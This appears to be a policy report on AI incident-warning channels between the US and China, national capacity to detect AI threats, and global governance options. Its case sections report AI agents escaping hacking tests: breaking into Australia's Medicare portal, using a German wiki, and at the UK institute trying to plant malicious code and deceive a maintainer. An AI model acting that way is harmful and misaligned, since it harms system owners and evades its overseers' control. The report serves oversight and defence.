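The telephones worked in all these cases. In 2023, China declined the call, and a better line would not have changed that. The earlier silences probably occurred because officials could not speak until their leaders had agreed on a position, and because silence was a way to show anger. A duty officer with permission to write down facts would help with the first problem but not the second.

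The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the closest parallel to an AI accident. The United States wanted to explain that the bombing was a mistake, but China suspected it was deliberate.

### Channels that rivals did use

By the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships were harassing each other at sea, and some had collided. On 25 May 1972, the two governments signed an agreement to prevent such incidents, less than three weeks after the United States began mining the ports of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. It prohibited specific acts, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships to simulate an attack, and generally required three to five days' notice of actions that would endanger shipping. Each navy reported incidents to the other's naval attaché, and officers from both navies met every year to review them.

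Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The agreement had no penalties and did not regulate submerged submarines, which both navies wanted to keep hidden. A similar agreement on AI might cover models already in use but leave out secret ones.

The best-known direct line, the Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963, carried typed messages. Operators at each end sent test messages around the clock. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, which the American and Israeli governments both called a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate, not to join the war.

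The closest thing to a worldwide duty to warn is a treaty that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet Union had told the world. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later. The drafters could work from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1985.

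Under the convention, a state must give notice "forthwith" if an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. It reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then adds details such as the weather and the likely spread. Each party must name a contact point available at all times, and the IAEA runs drills to check that these contact points reply. The United States and China are both parties.

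The convention still lets the country where an accident happens decide first whether it must report it, even though that country may want to hide it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source, and no country reported a release. The amounts in Europe were too small to threaten health, so the country responsible could have argued that it had no duty to report.

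| Channel | Defined trigger | Who receives a message | Routine contact | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | None | Operators on duty | Constant tests | Leaders used it in the wars of 1967 and 1973 |
| US-Soviet incidents at sea, 1972 | Specific acts and events | Naval attachés | Yearly meetings | Regular use, even when relations were bad |
| Early notification convention, 1986 | Release that could matter abroad | National offices, at any hour | Drills | Japan reported Fukushima in 2011; nobody reported the ruthenium |
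| US-China leaders' and defence lines, 1998 and 2008 | None | Offices of leaders and ministers | Little | No prompt conversation in 1999 or 2023 |
| US-China AI channel, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Talks planned for November | No publicly known use |

The channels used in all three of the more successful cases had duty staff and routine contact. A defined trigger seems less essential, since the hotline worked without one, but the leaders who used it wanted to send their messages. A trigger matters more when a warning would embarrass the sender, who may otherwise decide that the event was not serious enough to report.

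These are only a few cases, and the causes are hard to separate. Warships met so often that both navies needed a routine, whereas embassy bombings are rare. States can also suspend routine contact in protest. In August 2022, China cancelled maritime safety talks with the US military, held under a 1998 agreement, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

### Is a shared vulnerability enough?

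Supporters of the AI channel think it can work between governments that distrust each other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the governments need only acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. He argued that named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Teng, a commentator quoted by China Daily, points out that Washington and Moscow worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely. He would limit cooperation to shared dangers such as AI-enabled crime and attacks by non-state actors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, but warns that distrust could get in the way.

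The 1972 agreement supports the idea that rivals can warn each other, since two hostile navies signed it in the middle of a war. But a shared vulnerability gives a state a reason to want warnings, not necessarily to send them. A state gains most from sending a warning when its own model has got into the rival's systems, because the rival may find the intrusion anyway and mistake it for an attack. It gains much less from reporting a danger it has found in its own laboratory, because the usual reasons for secrecy apply and the rival may never find out. The channel is therefore more promising for accidents that cross the border than for early warnings about new capabilities.

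Sceptics see little sign that either side will risk being open about incidents. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation (training a model on another model's output). China called the accusation groundless. The US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. If China reported an incident with one of its models, American officials might learn how capable the model was and use this to argue for tighter controls. That risk would give Chinese companies good reason to advise their government against reporting incidents.

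**The channel may also depend on the wider relationship.** In earlier US-China talks on AI, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and focused on security and technology. China seemed to treat the talks more as a way to stabilise relations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. If it still does, it may suspend the AI talks over Taiwan, as it did the maritime talks. The channel would be less exposed to such a suspension if technical staff ran it separately from the dialogue.

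An alert could also look like weakness. When Washington sought talks in the summer, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). An American official who has to admit that a company has lost control of its agents may expect a similar reaction. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

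Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, takes a middle position. He thinks the channel is easily achievable as a confidence-building measure but doubts that the two countries will use it effectively. Lim and Kok also note that the private sector has no part in it, which may be the largest gap, because companies run the models and usually see evidence of an incident first.

### What would happen to one alert?

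Suppose an American company is testing its AI agents' hacking skills, and on Monday some of the agents escape and break into the network of a Chinese electricity company. The power stays on. Chinese engineers notice the intrusion on Tuesday and trace it to American computers. The American company doesn't work out what happened until Friday.

First, the published texts do not say whether or when the company must tell Washington, and California's reporting law might not cover an intrusion that injured nobody. Detection by Friday is also optimistic. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff found signs of the escape in their logs nine or ten days after the attack began. A one-hour deadline for governments would achieve little if the company took nine days to notice the incident.

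An American official then has to decide whether the event qualifies. Under Bessent's September description, it would have to be a possible threat to national security, which a break-in at an electricity company probably is. In November he spoke of a "serious incident", and someone could argue that an intrusion without a blackout is not serious. The two governments could avoid this argument by listing events that always require an alert, such as an agent's unauthorised entry into the other country's power, water or hospital networks. With such a list, the sender would not have to assess the damage before giving the alert.

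Friday evening in Washington is Saturday morning in Beijing, so the response to a warning depends on who is on duty over the weekend. A diplomat could accept the message but might not know which engineers to call or what to ask. A technical officer could ask for the addresses the agents were using and pass them to the electricity company within minutes. Regular drills with an invented incident would show whether a technical officer was available, without either side having to reveal anything about its models.

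Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that without shared criteria a technical event could look like an attack, according to EconoTimes. Suppose Chinese officials think that of every 1,000 such intrusions from the United States, 900 are spying and 100 are accidents. They expect Washington to report every accident, but also to pass off some spying as accidents:

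| Share of spying that Washington would disguise | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 50% | 100 | 450 | 18% |

A message that is fairly convincing from a sender with a good record is thus nearly worthless from one with a bad record. A new channel has no record, which is a reason to begin by reporting small incidents that the receiver can check.

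Timing also affects whether a warning is believed. A spy has little reason to reveal an intrusion that the victim has not noticed, so an alert on Monday night would have been hard to explain as a trick. By Friday, Chinese engineers have known about the intrusion for three days, and the alert may look like an excuse. Logs would make it more credible, but the United States might hesitate to hand over a record of how its best agents break into networks.

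The last gap is the lack of rules on what China may do after it receives the alert. It could block the addresses, demand the logs, publish the alert, ban the company's products or attack the computers on which the agents are still running. The nuclear convention is a partial model. It lets affected states ask for more information, which the sender should provide promptly as far as is reasonably practicable, and it lets the sender supply information in confidence. An AI agreement could copy both provisions and add a period in which the receiver defends its own networks but does not strike back, while the sender shuts the agents down. Without such a limit, American officials would have to weigh the risk of retaliation before sending the alert, and the agents would keep running while they decided.

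## What is lost when a country cannot observe AI threats for itself?

A government that cannot observe AI threats for itself hears about them later and cannot check what companies and allies tell it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia learned of it in September from an OpenAI email. Such a government also has little to offer in exchange for other countries' findings, and less influence when experts write standards. To detect and assess threats, a government needs staff, access, computing power, legal powers and contacts, and few countries have much of this capacity.

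### Later detection

Suppose country A has a 30% chance each month of detecting a new AI threat, and country B, with a smaller office, has a 5% chance. The chance that both miss it in a given month is 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%, so together they have a 33.5% chance of detecting it. The average wait for detection, in months, is 1 divided by the monthly chance.

| Who is watching | Chance of detection per month | Average wait |
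|---|---|---|
| A and B | 33.5% | 3.0 months |
| A only | 30% | 3.3 months |
| B only | 5% | 20 months |

If the two countries share everything immediately, B hears 17 months sooner thanks to A, while A hears only about ten days sooner thanks to B. A might conclude that B's office is not worth helping, and B's finance ministry might conclude that the office is not worth funding.

Both conclusions assume that A can see every threat and will pass on what it finds. If A shares only half of its findings, B learns of those threats after three months and of the others after 20, an average of 11.5 months. Some threats also appear only in B. A's institute, however good, may never notice a fraud that uses cloned voices in a language none of its staff speak, in which case B waits 20 months.

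Even a small share of local threats affects where extra money does the most good. Suppose one threat in five is visible only in B, and the countries share everything they detect. The average wait to detect a threat is then 6.4 months. Doubling A's monthly chance of detection from 30% to 60% reduces the wait to 5.3 months, while doubling B's from 5% to 10% reduces it to 4.2 months.

These figures assume that the two countries detect threats independently, so that A missing a threat doesn't make B more likely to miss it. If so, ten governments that each have a 5% chance of detecting a threat in any month would have a 40% chance that at least one detects it, and an average wait of 2.5 months. But if all ten rely on reports from the same company, and it has a 5% chance of reporting the threat in any month, they all wait 20 months on average and then hear at the same time. The cases that came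 to light in 2026 mostly resemble this second situation.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. (AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* dates the intrusion to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

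| Period in 2026 | Days | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the intrusion |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI had recorded it but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The warning had not reached the prime minister's office |

OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed a warning to an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

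Better communication within the Australian government could therefore have saved about a week out of thirteen. To save the rest, Australia would have had to spot the intruder on its own portal, or OpenAI would have had to notice and report it sooner.

The known damage was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company apologised on 29 September and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force. The article calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed. On 16 October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical"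 but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

### A public website and an empty inbox

Australia's warning depended on records that only OpenAI held. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki as a message board, the evidence was on a public website. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents used the wiki for roughly two months and that moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

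Even so, the public learned of it only on 4 September, when the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published its findings and Reuters reported the story. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet, according to CNA's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and it had refused to answer.

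The moderators in this case needed somewhere to report what they saw, and an official who would recognise thousands of strange edits as a sign of AI agents out of control. A national office could provide both cheaply, without a laboratory or access to an unreleased model.

On 6 October, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent. It is hard to know what the lack of reports means, because an Australian minister could truthfully have said the same on any day between 19 June and 9 September.

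Such a statement is more reassuring from a government that monitors closely, because it would be more likely to have heard of an attack. Suppose there was a 20% chance that a stray agent had entered a Singaporean government system that summer. If Singapore would have heard about 90% of such intrusions by October, hearing nothing reduces the chance to about 2%. If it would have heard about only 30% of them, the chance only falls to about 15%.

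Singapore's ministers seem to understand this. The day after Teo's reply, her colleague Tan Kiat How told parliament that the country could not just wait for others to report that they were hacking it (AsiaOne, *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'*, 2026). He wanted organisations to use AI to find weaknesses in their systems earlier, and said the government was running trials to build its own expertise on agents.

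### Stray agents at the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own problem much faster. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a test of hacking skills. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its account.

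The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the institute took up to three days to notice it, whereas OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion. But the institute had an easier task, because the agents were running on its own machines during a single exercise. It might still miss a foreign company's agent entering a British hospital's database.

The institute also admits to weaknesses in how it ran the test. It had no live monitoring designed for this test, so its general security monitoring raised the alarm. It had also given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the test itself created risk. A country that builds testing capacity therefore has to pay for containment as well. But because the institute held the records, it could count the actions, identify the models and warn others without waiting for a company to explain what had happened.

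### Checking what others say

The recipient of a warning has to decide how much of it to believe. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept access. The agency could check part of this on its own server, and its staff confirmed within five days that the vulnerability was real. It could not use that server to find out where else the agent had been, and the best record of that was in OpenAI's logs in the United States. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

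Independent researchers can do some of the checking, but they need access too. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing access. A government institute that tests models by agreement has the same problem, though it has more bargaining power because a minister could propose a law.

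A government that has its own evidence depends less on a company for information. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that after the British institute published its findings, Anthropic said it was working with the institute to get more details for its own investigation. In the Medicare case, by contrast, the government had to ask the company for the facts.

Governments also need to check their allies' claims. Britain's cybersecurity centre could vouch for the December 2026 warning about cryptography, but a government with no cryptographers of its own and no partner willing to show it the details had to take the warning on trust. It might reasonably believe the warning, but it would find it harder to justify an expensive replacement programme to its parliament.

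### Something to offer in return

Governments and companies share more readily with partners who can offer something in return. The British institute can offer developers skilled testers, test results and early notice of faults, and in exchange developers let it switch off filters that ordinary customers cannot. The institute then learns more and becomes more useful to developers. A country that starts with nothing to offer has trouble entering this exchange.

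Singapore's experience in October 2026 is an example of a country asking for information with little to offer in return. During a cybersecurity conference, Singapore and other states asked the main AI companies to notify governments of incidents in real time, according to Chee (2026), in *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack*. Officials from Australia, China, Estonia, the United States and elsewhere attended one of the meetings. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said every country depended on the companies because they had the technology, platforms and resources. The companies were cooperative in general terms, but he called the talks "a work in progress".

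A small country may still have something that nobody else can supply. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization because companies elsewhere were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Other countries needed the samples, and in 2011 the organisation's members agreed on rules that linked the sharing of viruses to the sharing of vaccines and other benefits. Indonesia had leverage because the outbreak was on its territory and its laboratories could collect the virus.

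The AI equivalent might be a record of how models behave in Amharic, Telugu or Malay, or of frauds that first appear in one region. A country has to collect such evidence before it can offer it. Governments can also bargain with other things, such as access to their markets or sites for data centres. Such offers may persuade a company to send notices, but they do not help the country understand them.

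### A voice in writing standards

Standards for AI testing tend to come from people who have done such testing, as the Network's first guidance did. A ministry that has never tested an AI agent will also struggle to give the technical reasons that ISO and IEC require before they count a vote against a draft.

The British incident already has this kind of influence. The institute drew lessons for other evaluators about limiting internet access and watching tests as they run. OpenAI said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to improve practices for high-risk tests, but a country without an institute has no obvious representative to send.

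Australian officials had hoped to influence how companies build, evaluate and release advanced models, partly through the country's new AI Safety Institute. Two analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute called this "a big ask for a middle power" in *Running amok*, an Open Forum article published before the Medicare breach came to light. They still urged Australia to be a strong voice on the governance of these models.

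Being a victim gave Australia a different, political kind of influence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and the government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. Political attention can put a subject on the agenda, but writing a reporting rule takes people who know the early signs of an escaped agent and can specify which events must be reported.

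### Capacity in eight jurisdictions

The budgets below cover different periods and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Jurisdiction | Testing body and resources | Legal power over developers | Access to new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute; about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | No general power to demand a model | Voluntary agreements, some with safeguards switched off |
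| United States | CAISI; up to about $10 million set aside for 2026, besides the intelligence agencies | Export controls; testing framework is voluntary | Before release, for several leading developers |
| European Union | AI Office; more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in AI safety | Can demand access and restrict sales | Strongest for models on the EU market |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute; about 30 staff in 2025, with plans to expand | Can investigate and advise, without penalties | By agreement |
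| Singapore | Institute at a university centre founded with S$50 million | No general AI law | By agreement; led the Network's language tests |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, new in 2026; A$29.9 million announced | No dedicated AI safety law yet | By agreement |
| India | Institute spread across universities and other partners; about ₹20 crore ($2.4 million) for safe AI in the national programme | No dedicated AI law | By agreement |
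| Kenya | No testing institute of comparable size | No dedicated AI law | No record of running a model in the Network's joint tests |

An ideal observer of AI threats would have Britain's testers, the EU's legal powers and America's proximity to the companies, but no government has all three. Britain spends several times as much on its institute as the United States has set aside for CAISI, but it cannot compel an American company to hand over a model. The EU has the strongest legal powers, although they may not cover a prototype that a company uses only in its own laboratory overseas.

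*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is the best recent comparison of countries. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public documents rather than budgets, with evidence up to 31 August 2026. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published it, and Chinese companies and foreign researchers contributed. It covers every country in the table except Kenya, and applies EU law to France, Germany and Italy instead of assessing the EU itself.

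About two thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. At most seven countries (under 30%) had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises, and at most nine (under 40%) had them for adversarial testing and safety audits. High-income countries were better prepared overall.

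Even the higher figure for monitoring may be too generous. Qiao and colleagues rated monitoring by looking for six things, including an office with monitoring duties, published risk reports and public warnings. None of the six measures whether a government has ever detected an incident before the company responsible reported it, so a country could score well and still first learn of an intrusion from a company. The study may also understate the capacity of secretive governments, since it counts only what they publish. Its results for lower-income countries cover only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, too few to support conclusions about other poor countries.

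Access to the most capable models is especially narrow. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking capabilities. The British institute tested it and published results that month, making Britain one of the few countries outside the United States with its own evidence about the model. Most other governments had to rely on what Anthropic and the institute published.

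Such access can also disappear. According to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Foreign users lost access because of a decision their own governments had no say in. Britain's access to American models depends on voluntary agreements with the companies, so a future order could interrupt it even if both the institute and the company wanted to continue.

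### When the main observer cuts back

Many countries rely on American agencies for information about digital threats, so American budget decisions affect them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and publishes warnings that defenders worldwide read, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. NIST dismissed dozens of probationary employees that year. The White House also proposed cutting NIST's budget by about $325 million, but Congress did not agree.

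A smaller CISA and NIST would not necessarily leave the US government less informed, since the NSA reportedly examines unreleased models too. But CISA and NIST publish much of their work, while the NSA keeps most of its findings secret. If the work moves to the NSA, the US government could become better informed while other governments learn less.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue is the clearest example of dependence on a single funder. Since 1999, it has given each publicly known software flaw its own number. Without a shared number, one company might name a flaw after the affected program and another after the attack, and a hospital might not realise that both warnings refer to the same problem. CVE is both a standard and a monitoring tool. Companies and security teams across the world use it, but the US government pays for it, and MITRE, an American non-profit,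 runs it.

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA extended the funding for 11 months at the last moment, so the service did not stop. Members of CVE's board announced a foundation that could take over the program with more varied funding, and the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May.

For 25 years, other countries had little reason to pay for a service that the United States supplied for free. Catalogues of this kind are close to best-shot goods, which need only one capable provider. The scare showed the drawback of relying on one provider, which can withdraw over a domestic budget dispute. A second database protects against this, but defenders lose some of the benefit of a shared catalogue if the two number the same flaw differently. Several governments could avoid both problems by funding one catalogue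 together, provided they could agree on who controls it.

AI monitoring has no catalogue as widely used as CVE, so governments could still share the cost from the start. They now rely on free American and British test results much as they relied on CVE.

### Can shared data replace national capacity?

The most ambitious model for shared observation is the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty has not entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The network operates anyway, and its roughly 300 working stations in dozens of countries detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases.

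A data centre in Vienna collects the measurements, analyses them and lists the events it finds. Every signatory is entitled to the same data, even if it hosts no station and has no seismologist. The organisation leaves each state to judge whether a country has broken the treaty.

This gives small countries a way to check what great powers say. In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The treaty organisation replied that its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, that were too weak for the data to show their cause. Other governments could therefore see that something had happened, but that the shared evidence did not establish the American claim. Without the network, they would have had to decide whether to believe the United States or China.

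Sceptics reply that a state without analysts cannot use such data. A foreign ministry needs to know whether an event looks like an explosion, an earthquake or a collapsing mine, and it cannot work that out from raw seismic recordings. The treaty organisation accepts this in practice, since it trains specialists from developing countries and supplies software and equipment for national data centres.

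In the earlier example, suppose country B receives all the data behind A's 30% monthly chance of detection, but its staff recognise only one relevant signal in ten. The data then give B a 3% monthly chance, which combines with its own 5% to make just under 8%. Its average wait falls from 20 months to about 13. If A or a common centre also sends finished analysis that B can act on, the wait falls to three months. B therefore benefits far more from finished analysis than from raw data, but it has to trust whoever produces that analysis.

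A common centre that belongs to all its members can reduce but not remove that problem. Countries may trust its analysis more than a rival's, especially if their own scientists work there. They still need a few people who can ask how the centre reached a conclusion and notice when it has missed something local. The Medicare email stated a clear conclusion and offered evidence, but it still sat unread for a day and a half.

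Monitoring AI differs from monitoring nuclear tests in where the data come from. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth whether or not the responsible government wants anyone to know. But an AI model that shows a dangerous ability inside a company's laboratory may leave no trace outside it. A network for AI would have to get that information from the company, through a legal duty or an agreement, and every member would depend on the same source.

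However, some AI incidents leave traces outside the developer's systems. The stray agents of 2026 edited a public wiki, entered a government portal and contacted the maintainer of a software project. If the owners of such systems sent their records to a shared centre, its analysts might recognise one agent's activity in several countries before the agent's developer did. A country that keeps its own logs and has someone to read them could contribute, even if no company ever gives it access to an unreleased model.

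## Should the work go to one world body, a club of states or a network?

A world body can give every government a seat, but current attempts at one have no power to inspect or punish anyone, and the United States opposes giving an international body control over AI. A club of allies can decide faster and share more secrets, but it leaves out China. A network of the specialised bodies that already divide up the work needs no new treaty, but there are some dangers that none of them covers. Aviation and nuclear energy have stronger institutions, but these depend on conditions that AI mostly lacks.

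### A body open to every state

UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued in Shanghai in July 2026 that a technology that will shape everybody's future should not be in the hands of a few countries or companies. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that have taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI.

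There is also a practical argument for a world body. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, calls for a system centred on the UN because, it argues, one country's rules cannot contain risks that cross borders, and no country escapes the effects. The stray OpenAI agents of 2026 support part of this argument, since they turned up on German and Australian websites and neither country had any say in how OpenAI ran them.

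The UN's own forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created alongside the UN's scientific panel. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* says the meeting was open to all UN members and to companies, academics and charities that registered in advance. The programme covered AI's social and economic effects, help for countries with little access to AI, safety and the compatibility of national approaches, and human rights. IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, reports that Guterres named four priorities (safety, red lines, capacity and transparency) and that participants stressed cooperation based on science.

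The Dialogue adopted no binding rules at its Geneva meeting, and its mandate is only to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Even discussion is slow with 193 members. If each spoke for five minutes, they would need 16 hours, which is more than two normal UN working days. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after the Geneva meeting ended, so a government that wanted to raise it at the Dialogue would have to wait ten months for the next session, in New York in May 2027.

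China has started a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including 12 in Asia and 10 in Africa, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said it had 38 founding members by 9 November. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to ratify it, and the organisation was still being set up.

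WAICO's powers look modest. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any state may join. The organisation will focus on building AI skills in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. The plans do not mention testing models, inspecting companies or collecting incident reports. Three days after the signing, China's state news agency reported that membership would put no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. This reassures governments that fear foreign rules, but also suggests a member could conceal a dangerous model without breaking any WAICO rule.

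The training could still be useful, because many governments have nobody who can interpret a warning about AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans to offer about 5,000 training places through regional forums. It also argues that China's diplomacy benefits from its cheap models, which anyone can download.

WAICO is open to all, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* points out that no major Western democracy has signed. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, sees WAICO as a way to normalise Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance, though she considers China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far. Of the Network's ten members, only Kenya was among WAICO's first 37 signatories.

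China does not present WAICO as a rival to the UN. China's 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects WAICO to complement China's efforts at the UN. But both the Dialogue and WAICO have attracted governments by requiring little of them, and it is unclear whether those governments would stay if either body started to inspect them.

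### A club of allies

Supporters of a club would start with the few countries that can build the most capable models or make the chips for them. The most detailed version comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Governments that control these steps can offer chips in return for good conduct. Belfield proposes four institutions:

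- **National regulators.** Companies notify their government before a very large training run, currently one of more than about 10²⁶ calculations. They also protect their models against theft, report large data centres and share safety test results. In time, regulators could refuse to allow a run.
- **An International AI Agency**, modelled on the IAEA. It grows out of the Network and AI summits, harmonises the national rules and checks compliance, eventually by inspecting data centres.
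- **A Secure Chips Agreement**, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each advanced chip has an identity number in a registry, and countries without certified regulation cannot import any.
- **A joint project** in which the United States and its allies train the largest models together.

Belfield argues that a joint project could be "more legitimate, secure, safe, nonadversarial, peaceful" than projects led by big technology companies or single states. It would also put the most dangerous work in a few well-guarded places, which suits a weakest-link task such as securing model weights, where one poorly guarded site is enough for a theft.

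The club's main failure is that its biggest rival stays outside and keeps developing AI. In Belfield's plan for the joint project, agreements with adversaries come in the last of five phases, when the adversary may already have caught up. By August 2026, according to Chatham House, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked in the top three on one index of AI performance. Its weights are free to download, so a country the club refuses to certify can still get a strong model, though it would need chips to run the model for millions of people. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for chips.

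Belfield's plan has also lost its first layer in the United States, the leading member. The plan built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report large training runs and their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the current federal testing framework is voluntary.

Existing allied arrangements require less. The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and companies have since reported on their practices through the OECD. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, brings allies together to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its members control some of the steps in the supply chain that Belfield wants to use, but they do not make chip sales depend on safety rules.

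### A network of specialised bodies

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with nobody in overall charge. Robert Keohane and David Victor argue in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that such a set may do better than any comprehensive agreement governments would accept, because of its "adaptability and flexibility". These qualities matter most when the future is uncertain and governments differ widely in what they are willing to do, both of which are broadly true of AI. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick extend the argument to AI in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They expect a patchwork of institutions, because the tasks are too varied and the states too divided for a single body.

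Much of this patchwork already exists. ISO and IEC write vocabularies, the OECD defines what counts as an incident, the Network compares tests and the EU makes binding law. Each can change its rules without asking the others. If the Network closed, ISO and IEC would continue their work on vocabularies, and American and Chinese experts would still meet at ISO.

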